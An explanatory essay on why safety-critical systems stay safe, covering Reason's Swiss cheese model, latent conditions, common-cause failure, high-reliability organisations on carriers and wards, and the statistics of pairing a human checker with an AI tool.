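# Why safety-critical systems stay safe: error reporting, challenge and recovery, and what AI tools do to them

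## The claim and the terms it uses

A safety-critical system, such as an airline, a nuclear power plant or a hospital, is one whose failure can kill people or do other serious damage. Researchers have long asked how some of these systems run for years without a disaster when the people working in them make mistakes every day. One well-known answer is that safety depends less on avoiding mistakes than on people noticing most of them, speaking up and correcting them before anyone is harmed.

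Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), of the Technical University of Munich, give a recent version of this answer in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. They write that safety-critical fields stay safe because "they preserve pathways for reporting, contesting, learning, and recovery", not because they eliminate mistakes. They worry that AI tools, once part of ordinary work, weaken these pathways, so that even a modest rate of machine error could leave an institution fragile. They call the article a perspective and offer no new data. For the claim about safety-critical fields, they cite one book each by James Reason, Nancy Leveson, and Karl Weick with Kathleen Sutcliffe.

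The sentence assumes that the fields it covers are safe. Commercial aviation fits that description well, but healthcare fits it less well. *Safety-III*, a paper by Leveson addressed largely to hospitals, reports general agreement that healthcare still has an unacceptable number of adverse events and has made limited progress since *To Err Is Human*, a famous American report on the problem, came out in 1999. Many hospitals have incident forms and checklists and still harm patients, so the claim can be right only if it is about pathways that work in practice.

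### The three authors

James Reason was an English psychologist who became a professor at the University of Manchester in 1977. His early research was on motion sickness. In the late 1970s he began asking students to keep "error diaries" of spilt tea, forgotten keys and missed appointments, according to *Professor James T. Reason C.B.E. 1938-2025*, by his collaborator John Wreathall (2025). A run of disasters followed, from Three Mile Island in 1979 to the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, and Reason shifted his attention from the person who makes an error to the organisation around that person. He is best known for the Swiss cheese model, in which safeguards are slices whose holes must line up before an accident can happen. He died on 4 February 2025, aged 86, according to the magazine Flight Safety Australia.

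Karl Weick, an American organisation theorist, spent most of his career at the University of Michigan's business school and died on 21 May 2026, aged 89, as Daniel Butcher reported in *Academy of Management Today*. He mainly studied "sensemaking", which is how people work out what is going on when events are confusing. He applied the idea to high-reliability organisations, which do hazardous work with far fewer accidents than one would expect. Research on these organisations began at Berkeley in the mid-1980s. Its first cases, as Karlene Roberts recounts in *Organizing for Reliability*, were the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California.

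Nancy Leveson is a safety engineer in the aeronautics and astronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Leveson (2011) writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that, in her first week as a computer science lecturer, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft phoned her about a torpedo project and something he called "software safety". She told him she knew nothing about it but would look into it, and she has worked on the problem ever since. Her central idea is the safety control structure, which consists of the people, machines and institutions that keep a system within safe limits, and the commands and feedback that link them.

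### One wrong dose

An example makes the field's terms easier to tell apart. Suppose a doctor means to prescribe 5 milligrams of a drug but types 50. The pharmacy fills the order as written. At the bedside, a nurse reads the label, thinks the dose looks far too high, and calls the doctor, who corrects the order. The patient gets the right dose forty minutes late. The nurse files a report, and a month later the hospital changes its ordering software so that doctors must confirm any dose above a set limit.

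An error is a planned action that fails to achieve its aim, whether or not harm follows. Typing 50 was an error even though the nurse caught it. Reason's diaries led him to distinguish slips, in which an automatic action goes wrong, from lapses of memory and from mistakes, in which the decision itself is faulty. The doctor here made a slip. Forgetting that the patient had already had the drug would have been a lapse, and believing 50 milligrams to be the correct dose would have been a mistake. A doctor who has slipped may well spot the extra zero on reading the order back, but one who believes the dose is correct will find nothing wrong, so someone else has to catch the error.

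A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss if conditions are unfavourable. The tenfold dose is a hazard once it is by the bed, and the unfavourable conditions might be a frail patient and a nurse at the end of a double shift. Leveson uses wrong medication as an example of a hazard and points out that it will not always hurt the patient; hospitals have to control it because sometimes it will. Errors do not always create hazards. Misspelling the ward's name on the order, for example, endangers nobody. A hazard can also arise without an error, as when a patient's kidneys begin to fail overnight and yesterday's correct dose becomes dangerous.

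Leveson defines an accident as an undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss, which may be injury, death, property damage or pollution. Hospital staff usually call it an adverse event. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The dose that the nurse stopped is a near miss, and so is a wrong dose that nobody notices and the patient happens to tolerate. A count of near misses therefore combines errors that the ward's checks caught with errors that did no harm only by luck.

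In *Human error*, a 2000 article in the *British Medical Journal*, Reason wrote that an organisation must analyse near misses, among other events, to find where the same error keeps recurring. Without that analysis, he wrote, people do not know where the edge is until they fall over it. People cannot learn this from a near miss they do not notice, and they may draw a false lesson instead. Leveson warns that when no losses occur, people conclude that the risk has fallen, although only their perception of it has changed.

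The rest of the ward story illustrates the terms in Kasneci and Kasneci's sentence. The telephone call was a challenge (they say "contesting"), which means questioning or overruling a decision, a plan or a machine's output before it does harm. Holding back the syringe and giving the right dose was recovery, which means detecting an error or hazard and returning to a safe state before a loss occurs or grows. The report came next, and the change to the software was the learning. Each step can fail even if the others work. The nurse may see the number and say nothing, the doctor may insist on it when challenged, or the report may go unread.

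Reliability and safety are different properties, though everyday speech treats them as nearly the same. To an engineer, reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. Leveson illustrates the difference with a gun. If someone fires it in a desert, pointing it away from themselves and with nobody around for hundreds of miles, the gun is reliable and firing it is safe. Firing the same gun in a crowded shopping mall is unsafe, even though the gun works just as well.

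Leveson concludes that safety depends on context and reliability does not. Her claim about reliability is a little too strong, because her own definition ties reliability to "given conditions". But the example shows that even the most thorough inspection of the gun could not establish whether it is safe to fire.

Reliability and safety are also distinct on a hospital ward. An infusion pump that delivers the 50 milligrams at exactly the programmed rate is reliable, but the patient is in danger. The nurse who declines to carry out a signed order keeps the patient safe by departing from instructions, and is unreliable only in that narrow sense. Leveson observes that operators who break procedure are praised when it averts an accident and punished for being "unreliable" when it does not.

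### The rival explanation

A simpler account is that some systems are safe because their parts are good and their people make few mistakes. It implies that accidents can be reduced by buying better equipment, training staff harder and automating tasks people often get wrong. The first assumption Leveson sets out to overturn is the engineering half of this account: "If components or systems do not fail, then accidents will not occur." She considers it one of the most pervasive beliefs in engineering.

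This view is clearly partly right. A ward that halves its wrong doses will, other things being equal, hurt fewer patients. In a paper on major accidents, Reason himself grants that engineered safeguards have largely protected many high-risk technologies against single failures. The accidents he studied were the remaining ones, in which several causes combined, many of them present long before the accident.

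Accident figures alone cannot decide between the two accounts, as a little arithmetic makes clear. Let *E* be the number of dangerous errors in a year and *c* the share of them that somebody catches in time. The number that get through is then

*E* × (1 − *c*).

If a ward has 1,000 wrong doses a year and staff catch 90 per cent of them, 100 reach patients. The ward could cut that to 50 by halving its errors and still catching 90 per cent, or by making the same number of errors and catching 95 per cent. Its record at the end of the year would be the same either way, even though it makes fewer errors only in the first case.

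To tell the explanations apart, a researcher needs to measure *E* and *c* separately in safer and less safe organisations that do the same work. If the safer organisations make fewer errors and catch about the same share, they are safer because of better parts and fewer mistakes. If they make about as many errors but catch a larger share, they are safer because of correction. An experiment that removed the bedside check, left prescribing unchanged and measured how much harm increased would be better still. In practice *E* is hard to count because most counts rely on people reporting their errors, so a ward that reports honestly will appear to make more errors than one that does not.

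The formula also helps explain why Kasneci and Kasneci are worried. If the share of errors caught falls from 95 to 90 per cent while the error rate stays the same, twice as many errors reach patients. But the formula treats *E* and *c* as independent, and they may not be, because people who use equipment that seldom goes wrong get little practice in noticing when it does.

A comparison of airlines comes close to the test, because airlines around the world fly much the same aircraft and train their crews to very similar standards. Reason (1997) reports in *Engineering a Safety Culture* that in 1995 a passenger's chance of being in a fatal accident ranged from 1 in 260,000 at the worst carriers to 1 in 11 million at the best, a factor of 42. He allowed that national and company resources play a part, but thought that differences in safety culture probably accounted for most of the variation.

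The figures are evidence against better aircraft as the explanation of the gap, but they are much weaker evidence against the explanation that crews at the safer carriers made fewer mistakes. Crews at the worst carriers may have made more errors, and the comparison doesn't separate the errors made from the errors caught. Fatal crashes are also rare enough that luck affects which carriers come at the top and bottom of any such ranking.

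### Three theories behind one claim

Kasneci and Kasneci cite the three authors side by side, which might suggest a common theory. They do not have one.

Reason emphasised defences and what he called an informed culture. He expected errors even in the best organisations. For him, managing them meant limiting the dangerous ones and, since that would never fully work, building systems that can tolerate the rest and contain the damage. He thought error rates mattered, but that it was unwise to rely on keeping them low. In an informed culture, the people who run and operate a system have current knowledge of what determines its safety, and much of that knowledge comes from staff who are willing to report their own errors and near misses. In the case of the wrong dose, Reason would have had little interest in who typed the zero and would have wanted to know how the dose got past the ordering system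 and the pharmacy.

Weick put shared attention first. Sutcliffe, who worked with him for almost forty years, writes in ASQ's *Remembering Karl Weick* that of all the ideas they developed together, she returns most often to the quality of attention. The organisations that Weick (2007) and Sutcliffe admired have five habits that keep people alert to small signs of trouble. Weick called reliability "a dynamic non-event" because people keep things steady through constant small adjustments, and since nothing then happens, hardly anyone sees the work. On the ward, he would have been interested in the nurse's feeling that the number looked odd, and in whether colleagues treat such a remark as normal.

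Leveson puts designed control first. She would ask why the control structure let 50 milligrams reach the bedside at all. The best remedy in her ranking is to design the hazard out, so that the dangerous state cannot arise. A ward might, for example, stock the drug only in quantities too small to hurt anyone. The next best is to make the hazard rarer, and the last is to detect and reverse it before it causes harm, although she would usually include that as well. This ranking fits awkwardly with the claim, which names recovery among the main reasons why dangerous work is safe. The arithmetic above also leaves out her first remedy, which neither reduces errors nor catches them. She is much closer to the claim on learning, since she lists a learning culture among the marks of industries that have succeeded in preventing accidents.

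Some of the disagreement is open. Reason presented high-reliability organisations as the prime examples of his approach. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the researchers who study these organisations, including Weick, have confused reliability with safety, and that following some of the researchers' recommendations could lead to accidents.

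## How errors pass through layers of defence

Reason's best-known idea, the Swiss cheese model, grew out of a much smaller problem, an everyday slip. *Good and bad reasons*, Larouzee and Le Coze's 2020 history of his models, describes how he was making tea one afternoon in the early 1970s when his cat came to the door howling for food. He opened a tin and put a large spoonful of cat food into the teapot.

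Reason saw that his mistake was not random. He was doing two similar jobs at once and had performed an action from one during the other. Nearly all his later work depends on the idea that if errors follow patterns, someone who knows the patterns can predict where errors are likely and change the surroundings accordingly.

### Errors and violations

The cat food error was a slip. Slips and lapses occur in actions so practised that they need almost no attention. People make mistakes when they apply a familiar rule to the wrong case, or when no rule fits and they have to reason from scratch. Reason took these levels of thinking from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer. In a passage the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, Reason points out that people may dispute a mistake even after it is discovered, because it is often unclear what the ideal plan would have been.

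Accident reports, including those on Chernobyl, led Reason to add violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule or procedure. They include sabotage, habits, and ways of getting a job done when the equipment or schedule makes it hard to follow the procedure. Suppose a ward requires two nurses to sign for a high-risk drug, but only one is free at four in the morning, so she signs alone. She hasn't forgotten the rule, so a poster reminding her of it won't help. She will probably do the same the next night unless the hospital changes the staffing or the rule.

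### Active failures and latent conditions

When a hospital discovers the missing signature, managers taking what Reason called the person approach treat the nurse as the problem and discipline or retrain her. Under the system approach, they assume that people will err and ask what made this act likely and why the other safeguards did not stop it. Reason objected to the person approach because the same circumstances tend to provoke similar errors whoever is on duty, so replacing the nurse leaves her successor exposed to the same error. He accepted, though, that blaming individuals is emotionally satisfying and legally convenient. He also cited a finding from aircraft maintenance, where assessors judged about 90 per cent of quality lapses to be blameless.

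The system approach distinguishes active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system, and it takes effect quickly. A latent condition is a weakness left by earlier design or management decisions, made far from the bedside, and it may lie dormant for years. Some latent conditions, such as understaffing, make errors and violations more likely. Others, such as an alarm that nobody trusts, leave a lasting gap in the defences.

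*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) uses the capsized ferry Herald of Free Enterprise as an example. The crew's active failure was to leave Zeebrugge with the bow doors open, but they were also overworked and short-handed, and management was pressing them hard to keep to a tight schedule. Reason thought such pressure was common because spending on production brings quick and fairly certain results, whereas feedback from spending on safety is sparse, often deceptive and perhaps only compelling after a disaster.

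Reason used figures from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, to show that trouble seldom begins on the front line. The institute's analysts examined 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. They attributed 52 per cent to human performance, 33 per cent to design and 7 per cent to manufacturing, so at least 92 per cent were man-made. Reason estimated that operators had initiated only about 8 per cent.

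He did not explain the 8 per cent. It equals 16 per cent of 52 per cent, and the analysts classed 16 per cent of the human performance problems as failure to follow procedures. If he calculated it that way, the figure leaves out operators who misunderstood the plant or misheard a colleague, and the true share is higher. The count also depends on how far back investigators look. Larouzee and Le Coze note that deeper investigations find more latent conditions. Even so, a third of the causes lay in design, and operators could not have removed those by taking more care.

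Reason compared latent conditions to "resident pathogens", which a body can carry for years before stress or another trigger causes disease. He therefore expected accidents to be more likely in systems with more pathogens, and more senior people to be in a position to create more pathogens. He also argued that although nobody can foresee every combination of events that might trigger an accident, an inspector with enough access can find an unworkable procedure beforehand.

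Reason wrote that the metaphor was "far from being a workable theory" and that its terms were too vague. He thought it would fail altogether if investigators could recognise latent failures only after a particular accident. To prevent that, researchers would have to find general indicators of a system's health and show that they were connected with accidents across many industries. Reason worked on such indicators himself in a project for the oil company Shell.

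### The Swiss cheese model

Wreathall and Reason first sketched the picture on a napkin in a pub in 1987. Reason was struggling with a book on human error and felt that he could not explain what goes wrong without first explaining what should go right. Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew a set of overlapping planes, and Reason added the holes. The planes came from "defence in depth", the nuclear industry's practice of placing several barriers between a fault and a catastrophe. In the early 1990s Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air safety investigation bureau, suggested comparing the picture to Swiss cheese.

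Reason published several versions of the diagram. The 1990 version had a plane for each part of an organisation, from senior decision makers through line managers to the people doing the work, with the defences last. The best-known version, from his 2000 article for doctors, is much simpler. Each slice is a defence, which may be a machine, a person or a procedure. Each hole is a weakness caused by an active failure or a latent condition. An arrow runs from a hazard through holes in all the slices to a loss.

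In the ward example, the ordering software had no upper limit for the drug, which was a latent condition and a hole in the first slice. The pharmacist filled the order without querying it, which was an active failure and a hole in the second. The nurse's check, the third slice, stopped the wrong dose, but it might not have if she had been at the end of a double shift.

Reason wrote that, unlike the holes in cheese, these holes are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location". A pharmacist may catch nearly every error at ten in the morning and far fewer at the end of a long night. Since the holes seldom line up, a dangerous system can run for a long time without an accident. But some holes don't move. The missing dose limit stays open until somebody changes the software, so every wrong order for that drug meets the same gap.

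Reason used the model to argue that effort should go into building better defences and removing latent conditions. He compared active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming even if people swat them one at a time, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

### What the critics say

The Swiss cheese model is popular, but people who use it do not agree on what it means. In a 2005 survey, *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger showed healthcare quality and safety professionals the picture without its labels and analysed the answers of 85 who said they knew the model well. Of these, 72 per cent recognised a slice as a barrier that protects patients, but only 31 per cent identified an active error as a hole. Asked how to make the system safer, 89 per cent chose plugging a hole and 32 per cent chose adding a slice, though both are right. The percentages are rough because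 the respondents were volunteers and Perneger decided which answers were correct. Still, the respondents considered the model useful but got only about two thirds of the items right, a poor result for experts when guessing would have given half.

Other critics complain that the picture gives investigators no method for finding the holes in a real organisation. Without one, they may keep tracing causes back until they reach a manager. Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004), in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, warned of "a desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders" in cases where the main cause might have been an ordinary human error. Reason had already worried in 1997 that attention had shifted too far towards causes remote from the accident.

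Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the critics attack only the simplified drawing of 2000. A richer version from 1993 has a separate path by which management decisions damage the defences without any unsafe act by the staff, and one from 1995 has arrows running both ways between levels of the organisation. They also think the picture's looseness has helped it, because pilots, managers and regulators can all use it to talk to one another. Their defence is reasonable for a picture meant to start a conversation, but it does not help an investigator who needs to know which of two latent conditions mattered more.

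They also suggest that some of the criticism has commercial motives, since safety experts sell consulting and a rival model is a product. Reason and Wreathall had a similar commercial interest, since they ran a consulting company together, and a critic's income doesn't affect whether the criticism is correct.

In 2006 Reason conceded that no experiment could refute his Swiss cheese model, and said he had never intended it to be scientific in that sense. After almost any accident, an investigator can draw the failed safeguards as slices with aligned holes. This does not show that organisations without accidents stay safe because they have more or better safeguards.

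Leveson goes further than these critics and regards Reason's model as a version of the 1930s domino theory, in which one event knocks over the next until someone gets hurt. She also objects that the model assumes the barriers are independent and treats the lining up of holes as partly random. The sociologist Hopkins (2023) answers the domino charge well in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, an essay for a volume in Reason's honour. The fall of the first domino is enough to bring down the last, whereas in Reason's model each failure is necessary for the accident but none is sufficient, so when one barrier fails the next will normally hold.

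Reason's text is better than his picture on randomness, since he wrote in the 2000 article that mishaps are "far from being random" and fall into recurring patterns. Hopkins grants in a footnote that barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but says this is not the fault of the model. The 1997 version supports him, because Reason drew the organisation's weaknesses underneath all the barriers, where one weakness could affect several barriers. The 2000 version shows only a row of separate slices, so readers will naturally assume that the slices fail independently, an assumption that can be wrong by a large factor.

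### When layers fail together

Suppose a ward has three checks on a prescription and each misses 10 per cent of wrong doses. If the checks fail independently, the share of wrong doses that passes all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses have a cause in common with the other two. The computer record might give a child's weight in pounds where it should be in kilograms. The doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse all compare the dose with the same wrong weight, and all find it correct. One per cent of wrong doses then gets past all three checks at once, while each check still misses another 9 per cent for reasons of its own. The total is about

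0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09³ = 0.01 + 0.0007 = 0.0107.

The ward's managers multiplied the three miss rates and expected one of 1,000 wrong doses a year to reach a patient, but about eleven now do. No check has become worse, so an audit of any one would still find that it misses 10 per cent.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for the same reason. It affects which improvements are worth making. A fourth check that reads the same record would lower the rate only from 0.0107 to 0.0101. With three checks, halving the misses they share would lower it to about 0.006, even if each check still missed 10 per cent overall. Adding a fourth check that did not depend on the record, such as a nurse weighing the child, would cut the rate tenfold.

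Several defences failed together before the mid-air collision over Überlingen, on Lake Constance. On the night of 1 July 2002 a Boeing cargo jet and a Tupolev airliner collided at nearly 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) sets out the sequence. Both aircraft were under the control of the centre in Zurich, where technicians were working on the system that night. The work put the radar into a fallback mode, which switched off the visual warning of a coming conflict. The controller did not know this, and nothing on the system indicated that the warning was off. He and his colleague had not read the written instructions for the work, as they were obliged to, but the instructions did not explain its effect on the equipment. The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were also out of service, and the backup telephone system had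 a fault. A second controller had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated on quiet nights for years, and the one who remained was covering two workstations.

About two minutes before the collision, a controller in Karlsruhe received a warning on his screen and tried to telephone Zurich, but could not get through. With 43 seconds left, the Zurich controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later the collision-avoidance devices on the two aircraft, which work without ground equipment, told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain followed the device's instruction. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller's, although the copilot questioned the descent twice, so both aircraft descended.

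A single night's work had weakened several of the layers, so multiplying the chances of failure for the second controller, the visual warning, the telephone and the devices on board would have given a misleadingly negligible number. The on-board devices were independent equipment and worked perfectly, but they depended on a crew who had just heard the opposite instruction from the ground. That crew's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. These were latent conditions in Reason's sense, and somebody could have found them before that night by reading the documents side by side.

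### An AI tool as an extra layer

Having a machine check people's work seems an easy way to add a layer of defence. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) makes that argument about laboratories. Zhou and colleagues had tested AI models on spotting laboratory hazards and judged them unsafe to use because none scored above 70 per cent. Radpour objects that this treats the AI as though it worked alone. If a person is also looking, harm requires both to miss the same hazard, and an AI that never gets tired ought to miss different ones. In one of Radpour's examples, a human who is right 80 per cent of the time works with an AI that is right 60 per cent, and the pair fails in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for the human alone.

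The multiplication is valid only if the human is equally likely to miss a hazard whether the AI has missed it or caught it. It also requires that the correct answer is adopted whenever the two disagree. Neither assumption is safe when the person can see the AI's answer.

Take 100 hazards. The AI misses 40 of them. A researcher working independently would miss 8 of those 40 and catch the other 32, which gives Radpour's 8 per cent. But suppose that the AI's silence reassures the researcher, who drops a correct suspicion in 12 of the 32 cases. The researcher has now missed 20 of the AI's 40 errors, or half, and joint failure is

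0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

The pair does no better than the human alone, even though the researcher accepts every good warning. Of the 60 hazards the AI catches, the researcher would have missed 12, and catching these is the AI's whole benefit. If the researcher also dismisses half of those 12 warnings, failures rise to 26 in 100, which is worse than working without the AI.

Radpour recognises part of this, noting that the gain depends on people acting on the AI's prompts and calling uncritical deference to wrong output the most dangerous case. Radpour still maintains that an AI used as an adviser or auditor makes errors largely unrelated to human lapses of attention, but gives no measurement of how related they are. The paper also treats false alarms as mere friction. This seems to understate the problem, since people learn to ignore a device that often raises false alarms, and Reason listed untrustworthy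 alarms among the lasting holes in a system's defences.

Some evidence suggests that the extra layer can help. Radpour cites clinical research in which AI decision support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 per cent. This cut of about 45 per cent is large, though smaller than the 60 per cent cut in the worked example with a weak AI. The tasks differ, so the comparison proves little, but it is consistent with a second layer that catches errors and is only partly independent of the first.

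A much better AI changes the result. Suppose it misses only 5 per cent of hazards, and the human accepts its warnings but overlooks nine in ten of the hazards it misses. Together they miss 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5 per cent of hazards, a clear improvement on the 20 per cent the human misses alone. But the human's check lowers the failure rate by only half a percentage point, so the laboratory has in effect one layer of defence where its managers believe they have two. If the laboratory also uses the same model to design the experiments, a gap in the model's knowledge can both create a hazard and cause the AI's check to miss it.

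## How high-reliability organisations notice trouble early

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, thought that extra layers of defence could never make some technologies safe. He developed the argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He used "normal" to describe serious accidents, even rare ones, that a system's design makes inevitable sooner or later, however careful the staff are. He concluded that nobody should build a system where such an accident would be catastrophic.

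Perrow was worried about systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. The parts of an interactively complex system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly changes others. The nurse who doubted the 50 milligrams had time to put the syringe down and phone the doctor. Operators of a tightly coupled plant may not have that time, and if the plant is also complex, they may act on a wrong idea of what is happening inside it.

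Perrow did not think redundancy would solve the problem, because every added safeguard is one more part that can interact with the rest. Dulac and colleagues retell an example from 1966, when a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. It blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Perrow's theory is hard to defend when he sorts whole industries by complexity and coupling. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that he rated aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners seldom crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He rated mining and manufacturing much lower, though mines and chemical plants have poor safety records. Perrow could answer that he predicted accidents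 would happen eventually, not that they would happen often. But then sixty years without an accidental detonation would not count against his theory, and it is hard to see what would. He also admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred an industry's coupling partly from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If so, we cannot use his classification to explain those accidents.

### On the flight deck

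A group at Berkeley looked for organisations that might have been expected to have such accidents but had not. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) name three in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*: American air traffic control, the electricity grid run by the Californian company Pacific Gas and Electric, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. They considered the carriers the most extreme case. La Porte, a political scientist who had been a Marine Corps pilot, got the team aboard, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*.

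An officer on an aircraft carrier told researchers to imagine San Francisco Airport shrunk to one short, rocking runway, with aircraft landing and taking off at the same time, live bombs lying about, and a crew of 20-year-olds, "half of whom have never seen an airplane close-up". Almost the entire crew changes about every forty months. No manual explains how all the tasks fit together, and probably no one person in the Navy knows them all. One researcher tried arranging aircraft on the ship's planning model and jammed the deck so badly that a real crew would have had to push a plane over the side.

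The carrier's crew ran flight operations almost as equals, although the ship had a steep formal chain of command and Rochlin and his colleagues had expected to see constant formal orders. Officers from different units settled the next day's flying by arguing about it, in person and by telephone, and appealed to a superior only when they could not agree. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck had the authority, and the duty, to stop flight operations at once if something looked dangerous. His superiors might criticise his judgement afterwards, but they did not punish him for being wrong and often congratulated him in public when he was right. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts later described how decisions pass to whoever has the expertise during emergencies and busy periods, and return to the normal hierarchy when things are quiet.

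The crew also checked one another continuously. When a jet lands, cables catch its tailhook and four engines below deck absorb the force. A team must set each engine by hand for the aircraft's weight. If the setting is too heavy, the hook can tear out, and if it is too light, the plane can roll off the end of the deck. As many as a dozen people around the ship listened as the crew called out and repeated the settings. Experienced listeners listened for departures from the expected routine rather than following every word, and they reacted almost instantly when they heard one.

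The four engines are in separate compartments with separate teams, so all four can be wrong together only if the tower gives the wrong figure. The tower also has further checks. This guards against common-cause failure much better than the ward's check, in which three people compared a dose with the same wrong weight.

In April 1987 the carrier Enterprise made its 250,000th arrested landing, which meant about a million arresting-engine settings. The ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a setting error. Experienced personnel guessed that the whole fleet had suffered six or seven serious errors of this kind in twenty years, and the researchers estimated the rate at about one in a million.

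The record is impressive, but it does not show why so few errors got through. The Navy did not require crews to report a wrong setting that somebody corrected, so the researchers could not tell whether the teams made very few errors or caught nearly all of them.

### What Weick added

Karl Weick, who joined the Berkeley researchers early on, wanted to know how people learn to run a system when trial and error is too dangerous because the first error could be disastrous. In a 1987 article, *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability*, he proposed that as technology becomes more complex, the people in charge of it need a matching variety of skills and viewpoints, and that this variety depends on good communication and on managers who delegate. He thought that stories, simulations and other people's experiences could teach what people would otherwise have to learn from their own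 mistakes. The carriers had plenty of this material, because sailors and officers moved from ship to ship and brought lessons with them as "sea stories".

Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, tried to explain what made the flight deck crew more than a collection of competent people. They called it heedful interrelating, and it has three parts. People contribute their own actions, keep in mind how those actions connect with everyone else's, and fit what they do to the needs of the whole. A sailor who sets his engine correctly but doesn't know what the tower or the pilot is doing does only the first. He will do well on an ordinary day, but if the aircraft coming in is not the one on the schedule, he has no reason to suspect his setting is now wrong.

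In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld described five habits that they believed keep small errors from growing into disasters. Three of the habits help people anticipate trouble, and the other two help contain it.

The first is preoccupation with failure, which means treating any small lapse as a possible sign that something is wrong with the system. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the 1999 paper, mentions a sailor who reported losing a tool. His report led to every aircraft being grounded, and he received a commendation. An engineer who admitted a costly error received champagne.

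The second habit is reluctance to simplify. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA managers classed the debris that struck its wing during launch as "almost in-family", meaning roughly that it resembled events they had seen and understood. An organisation with this habit distrusts that sense of familiarity and seeks out people who see things differently. Timothy Vogus, a management professor who studied with both Weick and Sutcliffe, gives a hospital example in Vogus, Lee and Mossburg's *In Conversation with Timothy Vogus about High Reliability Organization (HRO) Principles* (2025). Relatives and chaplains sometimes notice that a patient seems slightly "off" before any clinician does. Hospitals sent these people home as non-essential during the COVID pandemic, and Vogus thinks the hospitals lost part of their safety system as a result.

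Sensitivity to operations, the third habit, means keeping track of what is happening on the front line. Vogus describes a nursing unit that begins each shift by briefing everyone on all the patients, whereas other units hand over patients one by one. From the briefing, each nurse learns which colleague has the sickest patients and may need help.

The fourth habit, commitment to resilience, means keeping errors small and carrying on despite them. On the carriers, most officers and many senior enlisted men could do several jobs besides their own, so someone could step in if a team was overwhelmed or out of action. The fifth is deference to expertise, which the researchers had seen on the flight deck. In a children's intensive care unit that Vogus discusses, staff deferred to the respiratory therapists on anything involving breathing, even when a higher-status doctor was present.

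Weick and Sutcliffe's 2007 book *Managing the Unexpected* uses a fire to show what happens without the habits. On the evening of 4 May 2000, firefighters began a planned burn of 300 acres at Cerro Grande, New Mexico. The fire was more active than they expected. Around midnight Mike Powell, who was in charge, sent an exhausted crew down the mountain, which left six people to hold the line. At three in the morning he asked for twenty fresh firefighters. The dispatcher would not approve the request until a supervisor arrived at seven, and when the dispatch office answered again, the two sides argued about who would pay. The crew arrived at eleven. Two hours later the fire was officially out of control, and on Sunday 7 May winds of up to 50 miles an hour drove it towards Los Alamos, where it destroyed 235 homes.

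Weick and Sutcliffe find a lapse in each habit. The clearest concerns simplification. Powell had rated the burn's complexity with a scale he found on the internet, which scored each factor from 1 to 3. The correct scale ran up to 5, and the same judgements on it would have put the burn in the moderate to high range. People who relied on his single overall rating could not tell that it was too low. The higher rating would have called for more people on standby, and Powell was not qualified to direct a high-complexity burn.

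They are less convincing on expertise. They fault the dispatcher for deferring to a supervisor when Powell could see the fire. They also suggest that others may have deferred too much to Paul Gleason, a famous firefighter who took over the next morning, and stopped watching for trouble once he was there. Either could be true. But if too little deference and too much can both explain the same fire, an investigator can find a lapse after almost any accident, just as one can always draw the failed safeguards as slices of cheese. To get evidence for the habits, researchers have to compare organisations that have them with organisations that do not.

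### Do the habits explain the record?

Carrier aviation became safer. The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Navy figures quoted by Flight Safety Australia. The totals are not adjusted for how much the Navy flew each year. The aircraft and ships also changed. Rochlin and his colleagues themselves list an angled flight deck, a new optical landing system and radar control of the approach among the improvements made after 1946. Any of these might have saved aircraft without a change in how sailors treated one another.

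The fieldwork came closest to a test, though an unplanned one, when the Navy cut two weeks from the training period of one carrier the researchers were following, to save money. The crew had to finish its training in the middle of a demanding exercise, and the risks to people and equipment were "visibly higher". This suggests that safety depends on crews practising together as well as on having the right equipment. But the evidence comes from one ship, with no count of errors before or after the cut, and the observers who judged the risks already admired the training.

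Hospitals are better for comparison because there are many of them and they do similar work. Vogus and Sutcliffe developed the Safety Organizing Scale, a nine-item questionnaire in which nurses report how their unit behaves. According to Psych Safety's *The Safety Organizing Scale*, each item corresponds to one of the five habits.

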